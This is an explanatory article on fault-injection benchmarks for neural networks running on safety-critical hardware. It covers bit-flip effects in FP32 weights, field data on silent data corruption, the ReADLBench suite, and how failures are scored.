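# Fault-injection benchmarks for deep learning on safety-critical hardware: what they measure and what they miss

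## What happens when the hardware under a neural network fails?

Fault injection is a method of testing a running computer system, or a simulation of one, by deliberately introducing a fault and observing the effect. Deep learning researchers use it to measure how often a trained neural network still gives the right answer when the chip running it holds a wrong bit or computes a wrong sum. A fault-injection benchmark supplies the trained networks, a list of faults and reference results so that different groups can compare their findings.

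Neural networks now handle perception in machines that can injure people. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2024), a literature review from the Politecnico di Milano, gives driver-assistance systems, drones and rovers as typical cases. *Dependability of Alternative Computing Paradigms for Machine Learning* (Bolchini, Bosio and colleagues, 2022) also lists robotics, aerospace and healthcare. In an automatic braking system, the car acts on the network's output without a person checking it first.

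### A trained network in brief

The networks are mostly convolutional neural networks, which classify images or locate objects in them. Each network is a sequence of layers that starts with the image's pixels, and each layer turns one block of numbers into another. In a convolutional layer, a small filter, often three positions wide and three high, slides across the block. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under it by its own numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers passed between layers, called activations, change with every image.

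Most layers end with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Pooling layers shrink the block, usually by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood. The last layer produces one score per class ("car", "bicycle", "pedestrian"). A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the top prediction.

Even a small network has a great many bits that a fault could affect. A version of LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits, has about 3.3 million weights. At 32 bits each, they take up about 105 million bits.

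### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, all of which most people would call malfunctions. A fault is a physical defect or disturbance, such as a worn transistor. An error is the wrong value that the fault produces inside the machine. A failure occurs when that value reaches the output and the system delivers the wrong result.

A hardware fault does not always lead to a failure. A defect in a multiplier causes no error while the program is using other multipliers, and a wrong number causes no failure if the next operation multiplies it by zero. The same sequence of fault, error and failure repeats at each level of a system. If a network labels a pedestrian as a road sign in one video frame, the classifier has failed, but the car has only received a wrong input, which the next frame may correct.

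Some hardware faults make the program crash or hang, so the failure is visible. Others cause silent data corruption (SDC), in which the program finishes normally and returns a wrong result without raising an alarm. In a braking system, SDC is more dangerous than a crash because it doesn't trigger a backup, as a crash can.

Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault corrupts a value once and leaves the circuit intact. The standard example is a particle strike, in which a neutron or heavy ion deposits enough charge to flip a stored bit. Engineers call this a single-event upset or soft error. The usual model of a permanent fault is the stuck-at fault, in which a bit always reads 0, or always reads 1, whatever the program writes to it. Bolchini and colleagues list the physical causes of permanent faults: fabrication defects, latent defects that pass factory tests and appear later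 in use, ageing of the silicon, and environmental stress such as heat, humidity and vibration.

The distinction between transient and permanent faults is blurred for a network's weights. A particle strike on a multiplier corrupts one product in one image, but a strike on a memory cell that holds a weight affects every image until the program reloads the weight, because nothing in normal operation overwrites it. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that such flips can accumulate, and cite this as a reason to treat corrupted weights as permanent faults.

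Error-correcting codes (ECC) protect memory by storing a few check bits beside each word, which typically allow a single flipped bit to be repaired. The Milan review leaves out studies that corrupt only stored weights, because ECC usually protects the memories that hold them. Ruospo and colleagues think this assumption is too optimistic for cheap embedded devices. ECC requires extra circuitry and power and slows the device, and designers can justify omitting it by the belief that neural networks tolerate faults anyway. They add that radiation tests produce several errors at once, which ECC cannot handle. How much an experiment on weights matters in practice therefore depends partly on whether the product's memory has ECC.

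### One weight, one bit

How much damage a flipped bit does depends heavily on which bit it is, and the reason lies in how computers store fractions. The common 32-bit floating-point format, FP32, works like scientific notation in base two. Bit 31 holds the sign. Bits 30 to 23 hold an exponent *e* between 0 and 255. Bits 22 to 0 hold the digits after the point, called the mantissa. For ordinary numbers the value is

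(−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(*e* − 127).

Take a weight of 0.05, a plausible size in a trained network. It equals 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, so the stored exponent is 122, and the 32 bits read:

`0 | 01111010 | 10011001100110011001101`

The top exponent bit, bit 30, is 0. If it flips to 1, the exponent rises by 128, from 122 to 250, and the weight becomes 1.6 × 2¹²³, or about 1.7 × 10³⁷. If the lowest mantissa bit flips instead, the weight changes by 2⁻²⁸, about 4 × 10⁻⁹. Other bits give results in between:

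| Bit that flips | Part of the number | 0.05 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | sign | −0.05 |
| 30 | exponent, highest bit | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| 29 | exponent, next bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 23 | exponent, lowest bit | 0.1 |
| 22 | mantissa, highest bit | 0.034 |
| 0 | mantissa, lowest bit | 0.049999997 |

Only the flip in bit 30 produces an enormous number. Bit 29 already holds a 1, so flipping it shrinks the weight to nearly zero, which does little harm in a network with millions of weights. Bit 30 is 0 in every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude. If the magnitude is below 1, flipping that bit multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. If it is between 1 and 2, the result is even worse, because the exponent becomes 255, which FP32 reserves for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the result of operations such as infinity minus infinity. Formats with fewer bits, or with no exponent, behave differently.

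A stuck-at fault has the same effect as a bit flip if the stuck value differs from the stored bit, and no effect otherwise. If bit 30 of 0.05 sticks at 1, the result is the same as for the flip, but if it sticks at 0, nothing changes because the bit was already 0. Each bit of a fixed weight has two possible stuck-at faults, one of which always matches the stored value, so half of all possible stuck-at faults on a set of weights have no effect.

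Without the fault, the filter might produce a sum of about 0.4. With the weight at 1.7 × 10³⁷, an incoming activation of 0.8 gives a product of 1.4 × 10³⁷, which makes the other terms in the sum negligible. The filter uses the same weight at every position, so huge values appear in its output wherever the incoming activation is not zero. ReLU passes these values on because they are positive, and max pooling selects them because it takes the largest value in each neighbourhood.

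In the next layer, each filter multiplies this output by its own weights, perhaps 0.02 in one filter and −0.03 in another. The results are around 10³⁵ in magnitude, some positive and some negative, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. By the last layer, the class scores depend almost entirely on the weights along the paths from the corrupted filter and hardly at all on the picture. Softmax then assigns a probability of practically 1 to the class with the highest score, even though that class is correct only by chance.

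The effect of this fault depends on the weight's sign and the activation it multiplies. If the weight had been −0.05, the product would be a huge negative number, ReLU would turn it into zero, and the network would lose only one filter out of many. If the activation at that spot is zero, as it often is after ReLU, the fault has no effect for that image. An activation larger than 20 makes the product overflow to infinity, because FP32 cannot hold numbers above about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is only twenty times the corrupted weight. Later layers may then turn the infinity into NaN. Infinity and NaN are easier to catch because a program can check for them.

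By comparison, the flip in the lowest mantissa bit changes the product by only about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Neighbouring FP32 numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so rounding usually removes the difference before it leaves the layer.

Modelling a hardware fault as a single flipped bit is a simplification. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated stuck-at faults in the logic gates of a production data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that runs most large networks). They used over three million simulator hours on 63 small test programs. Of the corruptions that took the form of flipped bits, fewer than 40% involved only one bit. Infinities and NaNs (not-a-number values) made up 1.01% of the silent corruptions, so checking for them would have missed almost all of the corruptions.

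### How an injection experiment runs

Nobody can wait for a particle to hit the right memory cell, so researchers write the wrong bit in themselves. Ruospo and colleagues describe the procedure in its plainest form, in experiments that the group first published in 2019:

1. Run the intact network on a fixed set of images and save its outputs. This is the golden run.
2. Take one fault from the fault list. Each entry gives the layer, the connection (that is, which weight), the bit, and whether the bit sticks at 0 or at 1.
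3. Force that bit to the given value in the stored weight, and run the same images again.
4. Compare the faulty outputs with the golden ones, image by image, and log every difference.
5. Restore the weight and move on to the next fault.

Step 4 compares the output with the golden run, not with the true label of the image, because networks also make mistakes on healthy hardware and the comparison has to separate those from the effects of the fault. A fault may leave the scores unchanged, shift them without changing the answer, or change the answer. Researchers draw the lines between these outcomes differently.

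The loop is simple but slow. The group's server took about 47 milliseconds to run one digit through LeNet. The largest layer has 205 million possible stuck-at faults, so testing each of them on the group's 37 images would have taken that server about eleven years. The group instead injected a random sample of roughly 9,000 to 9,600 faults per layer, which at the same speed would take less than a day for the whole network.

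Their results agree with the arithmetic of the 0.05 example. The group called a fault unsafe if it changed the top prediction or moved its confidence score by more than 5%, and every unsafe fault came from an exponent bit. Faults in the sign and the mantissa had little or no effect. In a second set of experiments on a small version of YOLO, a network that locates objects in photographs, one crowded image of several horses was far more vulnerable to faults than the others, and under some faults the network detected a single sheep instead. These experiments used only seven photographs, so they illustrate that the input matters but do not measure how much.

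Software injection of this kind also does not test the physical chip. Other methods corrupt the registers of a real processor or expose the device to a particle beam, and the errors they produce can differ from those simulated in software. Fault injection shows what happens after a fault occurs, but how often faults occur has to be measured on machines in use.

### Chips that corrupt data in the field

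Since 2025, several operators of large data centres have published defect rates higher than chip makers' own targets would suggest. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's fleet are defective despite having passed factory tests, where the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently. That number ranged from 318 to 1,857 across eleven hardware platforms, with no clear improvement in newer generations. The researchers regard these counts as a lower bound because their tests cannot catch every bad chip.

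Meta (2025) gives the same order of magnitude, about one silent fault per thousand devices, against one per million for the soft errors of earlier years. Neither of Meta's figures comes with a period of time, so they show how the balance has shifted and cannot serve as failure rates. (Meta also uses "transient" for faults that appear only under certain loads or temperatures, which is not what the word means in fault-injection research.)

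Two reports from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, follow individual devices. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, ran a detector during 35 million GPU-hours of large language model training. It found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of these incidents showed up as training failures.

Averaged over the fleet, that is one incident in roughly two million GPU-hours, or more than 200 years for a single chip. But the faults were concentrated in particular devices, so the average is a poor guide to the risk for any one chip. Every detected incident was reproducible on the same GPU, and the count fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to 5 in the second as engineers removed the bad GPUs. Google's data fit this pattern, with the median known defective processor giving a wrong output about once in every 1,200 hours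 of checking. If cars followed the same pattern, a few would suffer silent faults repeatedly while most would never have one.

A permanent defect doesn't necessarily cause an error every time. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, and one run went wrong. This makes such chips hard to identify. The vendor's diagnostic tests take hours, and they detected two of eight GPUs that had already corrupted real work.

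The operators disagree on the cause. Google blames manufacturing defects, including some that worsen early in a chip's life, and does not attribute those early failures to end-of-life ageing. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and blamed wear. Only a quarter of the cases were found before deployment, while 40% appeared about a year after it, and the vendor's analysis pointed to electrical resistance that drifts under sustained heavy use. Both samples have weaknesses. ByteDance's is small, and Google returns fewer than a tenth of its defective chips to the vendor for analysis, choosing those that look interesting. The vendor could not reproduce any fault in 36% of those. Both accounts would also fit a defect that was present from the start but took a year of stress to show.

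ByteDance's two reports also differ on memory. Zheng and colleagues write that ECC protected the memory in their cases and that the corruption came from the computing circuits. Lei and colleagues traced one incident to GPU memory, where a single bit of a 32-bit number changed after the program stored it and before it read it back. ECC did not report the error. Weight-injection experiments imitate this kind of error, but it was one case among mostly computational ones.

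Companies have begun to work together on the problem. *Computing's Hidden Menace* (Parthasarathy, 2024) reports that in January 2024 the Open Compute Project, through which companies share designs for data-centre hardware, announced a group on the resilience of server components. The project has since published a white paper on silent corruption in AI systems, with contributors from NVIDIA, Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Ensuring AI Reliability*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that also promotes a chip-monitoring product, describes the consequences as especially severe in autonomous vehicles and medical diagnostics, but gives no measurements from either.

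The field figures all come from data centres, not from vehicles, aircraft or medical devices. Data-centre chips run hot and under heavy load around the clock, and operators can rerun a suspicious job on another machine to find the faulty one. Car makers also buy to a stricter standard. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for the computer architecture community, puts manufacturers' target at 100 defective parts per million for commercial chips and close to zero for automotive ones, which is a reason to expect fewer defective chips in cars. But actual defect rates can exceed these targets. In Google's data centres, the rate was at least ten times the commercial target.

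## What is in a fault-injection benchmark suite, and what is it for?

The result of a fault-injection experiment holds for one particular set of weights. Two groups may both report on ResNet20, a small image classifier with twenty layers, but if each group trained its own copy, the weights will differ, because training begins with random weights and depends on many settings. Even if the two copies are equally accurate, the same fault can do great damage in one and very little in the other.

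This makes published results hard to compare. Suppose one group reports that its protection method cut wrong predictions from 1% of injections to 0.5%, while another reports a cut from 0.6% to 0.4%. The first group's larger reduction may reflect a network that was more fragile to begin with rather than a better method.

In *Benchmark Suite for Resilience Assessment of Deep Learning Models*, Bolchini, Bosio and colleagues (2026) injected the same faults into five copies of ResNet20, all about 91% accurate, and got different results from each. They argue that researchers who care only about accuracy can compare networks by architecture, data, training process and score, but that those who study hardware faults also need the implementation itself. The group built a suite to supply these implementations, called ReADLBench after its online repository.

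### Dependability benchmarks before neural networks

Dependability benchmarks existed before they were applied to deep learning. In 1999 a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing set up a special interest group on dependability benchmarking, and between 2000 and 2004 the European Commission partly funded the DBench project. *Dependability Benchmarking for Computer Systems* (Kanoun and Spainhower, 2008) collects this and related work in sixteen chapters. It covers web servers, operating systems, car-engine controllers and soft errors in microprocessors, among other topics, but not neural networks.

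*A Dependability Benchmark for OLTP Application Environments* (Vieira and Madeira, 2003), for example, describes a DBench benchmark for the databases that businesses use to process orders and payments. Vieira and Madeira first ran the workload from TPC-C, an established speed test that simulates a wholesale supplier, without faults. They then ran it repeatedly, injecting one fault each time and restoring the system before the next. The 97 faults all imitated mistakes by a database administrator, such as deleting a table or shutting the machine down abruptly. Among other things, they measured transactions per minute and availability, the share of time for which the database could respond. Of the ten systems compared, the one with the best availability ranked eighth in speed without faults, so a buyer who looked only at speed would not have chosen it.

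Vieira and Madeira call the set of faults the faultload. The benchmark consists of the faultload, the workload, the measures and the rules for running the test. In a benchmark for image classifiers, the test images are the workload and the fault list is the faultload.

*Dependability Benchmarking*, a page from ITACA, a research institute in Valencia that took part in DBench, requires a benchmark to be repeatable, reproducible, representative, portable and cost-effective. A benchmark is repeatable if the same group gets the same result, at least statistically, when it runs the test again, and reproducible if another group does too. A representative benchmark uses work and faults that resemble those in real use. A portable benchmark can run on different systems. Vieira and Madeira found portability hardest to achieve for the faults, because each fault needs an equivalent on every system.

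In *Dependability Benchmarking*, Kanoun, Koopman and colleagues (2008) put agreement above all of these. In their view, a test becomes a benchmark when computer makers and buyers accept it as a fair basis for comparison. They conceded that by this standard no established dependability benchmark existed yet.

They also explained why progress would be slow. A buyer can check a speed benchmark against a working system within hours or days, but it may take months or years to find out whether a dependability benchmark predicted anything. The companies with the best records of real faults have commercial reasons to keep them private. Many faults also depend so much on the system and its surroundings that they have little relevance to another machine.

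Even a good dependability benchmark gives only relative scores. Vieira, Madeira and colleagues (2012), in *Resilience Benchmarking*, call a measure conditional if it describes how a system behaves under the faults in the test. An unconditional measure, such as reliability in service, also requires data on how often faults occur. Fault-injection scores for neural networks are conditional, so they can rank two networks but don't show how many wrong answers a car will produce in a year.

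### Injection tools and performance benchmarks

A benchmark suite is different from an injection tool, which is the program that corrupts the values. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) names four such tools for neural networks: Ares, TensorFI, PyTorchFI and MRFI. TensorFI and PyTorchFI work with TensorFlow and PyTorch respectively, the two software frameworks researchers most often use to build neural networks for these experiments. The user of a tool chooses the network, the images and the faults, so two groups can use the same tool and still produce results that aren't comparable.

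ReADLBench relies on SFIadvancedmodels, a tool from the Politecnico di Torino. Its documentation, cad-polito-it's *Fault Injection Tool for the Reliability Assessment of Deep Learning Algorithms*, explains that the tool draws up a fault list, injects each fault and counts the outcomes. One line of an example list gives the layer as `features.0`, the position as (3, 0, 2, 1) and the bit as 15. The layer and position identify a single weight in the first layer of the VGG-11 network, at filter 3, colour channel 0, row 2 and column 1, counting from zero.

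The documentation also gives sample results for a fault in bit 13 of another first-layer weight. Of 10,000 test images, 701 produced exactly the same scores as in the golden run, 9,298 produced different scores but the same class, and one changed class.

The documentation describes the faults in these lists as stuck-at faults, but it also describes the listed bit as flipped, and the lists have no column for the value at which the bit sticks. This matters to anyone who reuses the lists because a flip always changes the stored value, while half of all possible stuck-at faults do not. A sample of stuck-at faults will therefore show many more harmless faults than a sample of flips, and this alone can make two studies' results differ.

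Fault-injection benchmarks differ from performance benchmarks for AI hardware, such as *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a suite for car computers that the industry consortium MLCommons developed with the Autonomous Vehicle Computing Consortium. The suite mainly measures latency, the time the computer takes to respond. On its results page, also titled *MLPerf Automotive*, MLCommons justifies this choice by noting that such a system works in real time and often has to meet functional-safety requirements. But the test injects no faults, so a car computer could respond promptly in it and still be prone to silent data corruption.

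Bolchini and colleagues make the same distinction between their suite and OBPMark, which the European Space Agency and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center use to compare the performance of computers for spacecraft. They also mention a safety benchmark from MLCommons, which tests how AI systems handle hazardous prompts and does not cover faulty chips.

Performance suites can still supply the workload for fault injection, as TPC-C did for databases. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) takes its tasks from MLPerf Tiny, a suite for very small devices, and flips each bit of a network's parameters with a set probability, in about 100 random trials per setting. Other groups can repeat such an experiment on the same tasks, but to compare results fault by fault, they would also need the same weights and random draws.

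### What ReADLBench contains

Bolchini and colleagues wanted to save others the effort of building and training networks, give the field a common basis for comparing methods, and move towards a shared collection of methods and tools.

A researcher with a new protection method can apply it to one of the released networks, inject the listed faults, and compare the results with the published figures for the unprotected network. Someone with a faster way of estimating resilience can check its estimates against the same figures. The networks were not designed to withstand faults, which makes them a suitable baseline.

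The suite has 16 trained models from 11 architectures. Ten of the architectures classify images: four sizes of ResNet (18, 20, 32 and 44), two each of DenseNet and VGG, and one each of GoogLeNet and MobileNetV2. The other, DeepLabV3, performs segmentation, assigning a class to every pixel of an image.

The classifiers use three datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in 10 classes, each 32×32 pixels, with 10,000 set aside for testing. CIFAR-100 is similar but has 100 classes of 600 images each. GTSRB has more than 50,000 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. DeepLabV3 was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and tested on PASCAL VOC 2012, a similar collection with 20 object classes.

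The suite covers fifteen of the thirty possible combinations of its ten classifier architectures and three datasets, so users cannot always compare two architectures on the same images.

The group started from public PyTorch code, adapted each network to its dataset and trained it. They then needed the same networks in TensorFlow. Retraining would have produced different weights, so they converted the trained models with Nobuco, an open-source program that copies a network's structure and weights from PyTorch to TensorFlow.

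The user still has to specify the change in image layout, because PyTorch puts the colour channels before height and width and TensorFlow puts them last. The user also has to tell Nobuco how to translate certain operations, such as softmax. The two frameworks name the same layers differently, so the group wrote a script to replace the names in the fault lists. The converted models have almost the same fault-free accuracy as the originals, but they respond differently to some faults.

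ONNX, an open format for moving networks between frameworks, would have been a more obvious choice, but Bolchini and colleagues rejected it because it gives no direct access to a model's internals. They argue that with ONNX, only faults in the weights and activation functions would mean the same thing in every implementation, and they wanted a wider scope. However, every fault in their published campaigns is in a weight, so their objection applies more to the suite they hope to build than to the one they have released.

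The repository contains each model's code and trained weights, the training settings, the fault lists for both frameworks and the results. The group has also released an injection tool for each framework. According to *Enhancing AI Systems Safety and Reliability*, a conference poster by Turco, one of the suite's developers, the lists contain 16,600 faults for each classifier and 1,852 for DeepLabV3. The lists are random samples of all possible faults.

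The campaigns still took 38 days of continuous computing in total, mostly on machines with consumer graphics cards. The group ran the whole test set for every fault, which came to 166 million classifications for a single copy of ResNet20. Anyone who can use the published baseline avoids repeating that work, but still has to run the injections on a new or modified network.

### The six axes and what the first release covers

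Bolchini and colleagues classify every benchmark by six properties, or axes, that affect resilience. The scheme covers much more than the first release does.

| Axis | Options or details in the scheme | First release |
|---|---|---|
| Software framework | PyTorch, TensorFlow | Both |
| Hardware platform | CPU, GPU, TPU (Google's AI chip), FPGA (reprogrammable chip), systolic array (grid of multipliers), ASIC (custom chip) | No platform-specific faults; GPUs ran the software simulations |
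| Task | Image classification, object detection, segmentation, regression | Classification (15 models), segmentation (1 model) |
| Dataset | Source, type of data, exact training and test sets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, and COCO with PASCAL VOC 2012; images only |
| Training process | Learning rate, batch size, number of epochs, dropout, regularisation, data augmentation | Settings recorded for each model |
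| Data representation | Floating point with 8, 16 or 32 bits; integers with 8, 16 or 32 bits; Brain Float; Posit with 16 or 32 bits | 32-bit floating point (FP32) only |

The hardware axis has not yet been put into practice. The group ran its experiments on GPUs, but the injector changes a stored weight in software, which would be possible on any machine that can run the network. The results are therefore not specific to how a GPU or any other chip fails. Bolchini and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of faults in the processor itself would depend on how each layer is implemented.

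The restriction to FP32 matters for small devices, which often run networks with 8-bit integers to save memory and power. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so a bit flip cannot change its value from 0.05 to 10³⁷. The fault lists also don't apply to these networks, since most of the bits they specify don't exist in the smaller format.

The suite also covers a narrow range of tasks, even though its developers motivate it with safety-critical systems. A driver-assistance system has to locate pedestrians in an image, but the suite has no object detector. Its traffic-sign networks come closest to a task in a car, but they only classify images that already show a sign. All 16 models are convolutional networks, so the suite leaves out transformers, the architecture behind large language models and many newer vision systems.

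None of the six axes records the fault model. In DBench the faultload was one of the main parts of a benchmark, but Bolchini and colleagues mention the fault model only as something that varies with the hardware platform. Their campaigns use a single fault model, in which one bit is stuck in one weight of a convolutional or fully connected layer. If later contributors add bit flips in activations or errors in several bits at once, the scheme will need a field for the fault model. Otherwise, two results with the same entries on all six axes could come from different kinds of fault.

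### How well it meets the older criteria

ReADLBench does best on repeatability. It fixes the weights, the images and the fault list, so another group can inject exactly the same faults. Bolchini and colleagues suspect that even a different graphics driver can change the rounding, so small differences may remain. These could change how many faults leave the scores exactly unchanged, but they should rarely change the predicted class.

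Portability is more limited. The suite works in two frameworks, and any system that stores the same FP32 weights could in principle use the same faults, but hardening a network often requires changing it. Limiting the activation range leaves the weights unchanged, so the fault list still applies. Retraining changes the value of every weight, so faults at the listed locations no longer produce the same errors. Adding layers creates weights that the list doesn't cover.

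Vieira and colleagues recommend that a dependability benchmark include rules to prevent biased results, but the 2026 paper on ReADLBench gives none for these cases, so two groups could inject different faults and both report an improvement "on ReADLBench".

Designers could also tune a system to a fixed public list of faults. Kanoun and colleagues recall that designers tuned systems, especially compilers, to do well on particular speed benchmarks. The ResNet20 list contains about one in a thousand of the possible faults, so a designer could in theory protect only the weights on the list. Testing with a new random sample, which the released tools can generate, would reveal this.

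The suite is weakest on representativeness, and its faults are a bigger problem than its images. A stuck bit in a weight is a reasonable model of a defective memory cell without error correction. But we can learn little from it about defects in arithmetic circuits, or about errors in several bits at once, which were common in the simulations by Tung and colleagues.

*From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026) raises a related objection to studies that alter a layer's inputs or outputs in software. It argues that these changes form patterns that don't match those from real hardware faults, so the researchers injected faults into a detailed model of the chip's circuits instead. Their criticism is not aimed at faults in weights, but it would apply if ReADLBench widened its scope simply by adding software faults in activations. Circuit-level models also have limits. The researchers' prototype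 was too small for large language models, so they tested those with a software simulator that they designed to mirror the circuit's behaviour.

The cost is acceptable for a university group, but ReADLBench lacks broad agreement. All ten developers work at universities or public research institutes, and no chip maker, car maker or certification body took part as an author. Under the definition that Kanoun and colleagues gave in 2008, ReADLBench is therefore a proposal for a benchmark. Bolchini and colleagues present it as a first version and hope the research community will extend it.

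### Uptake and rivals

There is little sign of that extension yet. The suite's entry in a European research-data catalogue, *ReADLBench* (Bosio, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025), lists version 1, last updated in July 2025. Turco's poster from the 2026 DATE conference on chip design and testing describes the same 16 FP32 models. *A Benchmark Suite to Evaluate DNN's Resilience*, a short companion paper by Bolchini, Bosio and colleagues, lists further tasks, data formats and hardware targets as future work.

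No outside group appears to have published results on ReADLBench so far. The suite could help to evaluate methods for choosing faults, but Bires and colleagues tested theirs on other networks in September 2026, with good reason. To check their estimates, they injected every possible single-bit flip into the activations of ResNet8 on 5,000 images, which is feasible only because ResNet8 is so small. They also tested image transformers. ReADLBench has no network as small as ResNet8 and no transformers, and its reference results cover only weights.

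There also seems to be no rival suite with shared models, fault lists and results. The closest alternatives provide some of these. Bolchini and colleagues note that the Dependable Systems Lab at the University of British Columbia releases its injection tools and the networks from its studies. Turco's group has published the Faulty Output Dataset, which contains 68,000 image-fault pairs from a network that segments street scenes. People labelled each pair as critical or not. The dataset is useful for testing programs that detect bad outputs, and its street scenes are closer to driving conditions than CIFAR-10's images are, but it covers only one network.

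For language models, researchers have mostly built fault-injection tools and measured the damage with existing tests of ability. *GoldenTransformer* (Howard, 2025) presents a tool that corrupts a transformer's weights, activations or attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another. *BitFlipScope* (2025) compares scores before and after injection on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) uses programming problems from LiveCodeBench and its own injection tool, which flips either a fixed number of bits or a set proportion of them. A drop in MMLU accuracy and a drop in solved programming problems have no common scale, so these scores can't be used to compare how well the models withstand faults. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) studies language models that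 act as agents.

A suite for language models would be easier to start than ReADLBench in one respect. Few groups can afford to train a large model, so they download open models, and everyone who tests the same release starts with the same weights. The suite would still need an agreed set of tasks, a fault list and reference results. Producing these would take a lot of computing time, since the LiveCodeBench experiments took 3,200 GPU-hours, or about 133 days on a single GPU.

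## What counts as a failure, and how is it scored?

The reference results in ReADLBench are percentages, such as the share of classifications that went wrong while a fault was present. To interpret them, readers need to know how the researchers sorted the outcomes and what they divided by. Research groups differ on both, even when they use the same terms.

### Outcomes for image classifiers

Bolchini and colleagues sort classifications into three outcomes: masked, non-critical and SDC-1. Many other groups add the detected unrecoverable error (DUE). Suppose the intact network gives an image scores of 0.90 for "car", 0.08 for "truck" and 0.02 for "bird":

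| Outcome | Meaning | Scores with the fault present |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | The scores are exactly the same | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 |
| Non-critical | The scores change but the predicted class does not | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 |
| SDC-1 | The top prediction is wrong | 0.30, 0.65, 0.05 |
| DUE | The program crashes or hangs | None |

A non-critical outcome, in which the scores are wrong but the prediction is unchanged, is still a silent data corruption (SDC). In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) call this "safe SDC" and a changed prediction "critical SDC".

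The distinction between masked and non-critical faults matters little to someone who only uses the predicted class, but the masked share helps check the experiment. In their companion paper, Bolchini and colleagues report that 41.65% of faults in the PyTorch version of ResNet20 were masked. That is too low for stuck-at faults, because at least about 50% of them should be masked, and chance would not explain an eight-point gap in a sample of more than 16,000 faults. The injector may have flipped the listed bits, as its documentation suggests, or rounding may have differed between the golden and faulty runs. If the injector flipped the bits, real stuck-at faults would produce only about half the published SDC-1 rate.

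DUE has two meanings in this literature. Esposito and colleagues use it to mean a crash or hang, usually caused by the program trying to use an invalid memory address. Their software injections into weights never caused one, because weights are not used as addresses. When they corrupted GPU registers, which also hold addresses, up to 47.5% of faults in one network caused a crash or hang.

*Hardware faults that matter* (Qutub, Geissler and colleagues, 2022) uses DUE to mean an infinity or NaN inside the network. The program keeps running, and the error is detectable only if someone has added a check. ReADLBench has no class for either kind of DUE, so a run that produced NaN scores would have to go into one of its three classes.

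The percentages also depend on which bits the researchers corrupted. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023) reports a silent error rate of 11.8% for the image classifier VGG-16, with faults injected only into exponent bits. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023) reports typical rates of 1–3% for single bit flips in FP32 networks. These results are compatible, because exponent bits make up a quarter of an FP32 number. If flips in the other bits do no harm, a rate of 11.8% for exponent bits becomes about 3% across all bits.

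### Wrong compared with what?

A "wrong" prediction can mean one that differs from the golden run's prediction or from the image's true label. Bolchini and colleagues define SDC-1 as a wrong prediction without specifying which they mean. In their companion paper, they compare the faulty output with the fault-free output, which suggests they mean the golden run, but they also describe a non-critical fault as one that keeps the "correct" prediction.

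The choice of what counts as a failure can change the score substantially. Suppose a network classifies 9,100 of 10,000 images correctly, and a fault changes 100 of its answers. Sixty change from right to wrong, 30 from one wrong class to another, and 10 from wrong to right.

| What is counted | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that differ from the golden run | 100 of 10,000 | 1.00% |
| Answers that differ from the true label | 950 of 10,000 | 9.50% |
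| Right answers that became wrong | 60 of 9,100 | 0.66% |
| Net loss of correct answers | 50 of 10,000 | 0.50 percentage points |

The 9.5% figure does not measure the fault's effect, because 890 of the errors it counts also occur on healthy hardware. The other three figures are defensible. Comparing with the golden run needs no labels and catches every change, but it also counts as failures the ten answers that the fault corrected by chance.

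Comparing several networks complicates the third row, because each network classifies different images correctly. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025), a study of satellite anomaly detection, therefore reports two rates. The "absolute" rate uses the same fixed set of correctly classified samples for every model, while the "relative" rate uses a separate set for each model, which depends on that model's accuracy.

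Esposito and colleagues also measure the damage as relative accuracy degradation (RAD):

RAD = (fault-free accuracy − accuracy with the fault) / fault-free accuracy.

In the example, accuracy falls from 91% to 90.5%, so RAD is 0.5 / 91, or about 0.0055. If a fault makes the network give the same answer for every image, the network is still 10% accurate on a test set with ten equally common classes, and RAD is 81 / 91, or 0.89. With 100 such classes, accuracy is only 1% and RAD is closer to 1. RAD is therefore hard to compare across datasets. It can also be zero when many answers have changed, if the fault corrects as many answers as it spoils.

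### Near misses and dangerous mistakes

SDC-1 gives every wrong class the same weight. *SAFFIRA* (Taheri, Daneshtalab and colleagues, 2024) adds several finer scores for faults in systolic arrays. One of them, SDC-5, is meant to show how often the correct label drops out of the five highest-ranked classes. The paper reports averages of about 82% for SDC-1 and 93.5% for SDC-5 on two versions of LeNet-5.

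These numbers can't both be right under that definition, because a label that has dropped below fifth place is also not in first place, so SDC-5 can never be higher than SDC-1. Confusing the true label with the golden run's output doesn't explain the gap of more than eleven points, since the intact networks agreed with the true label on about 95% of images. The program may have counted any change among the top five classes, which would be a much milder failure than the text describes.

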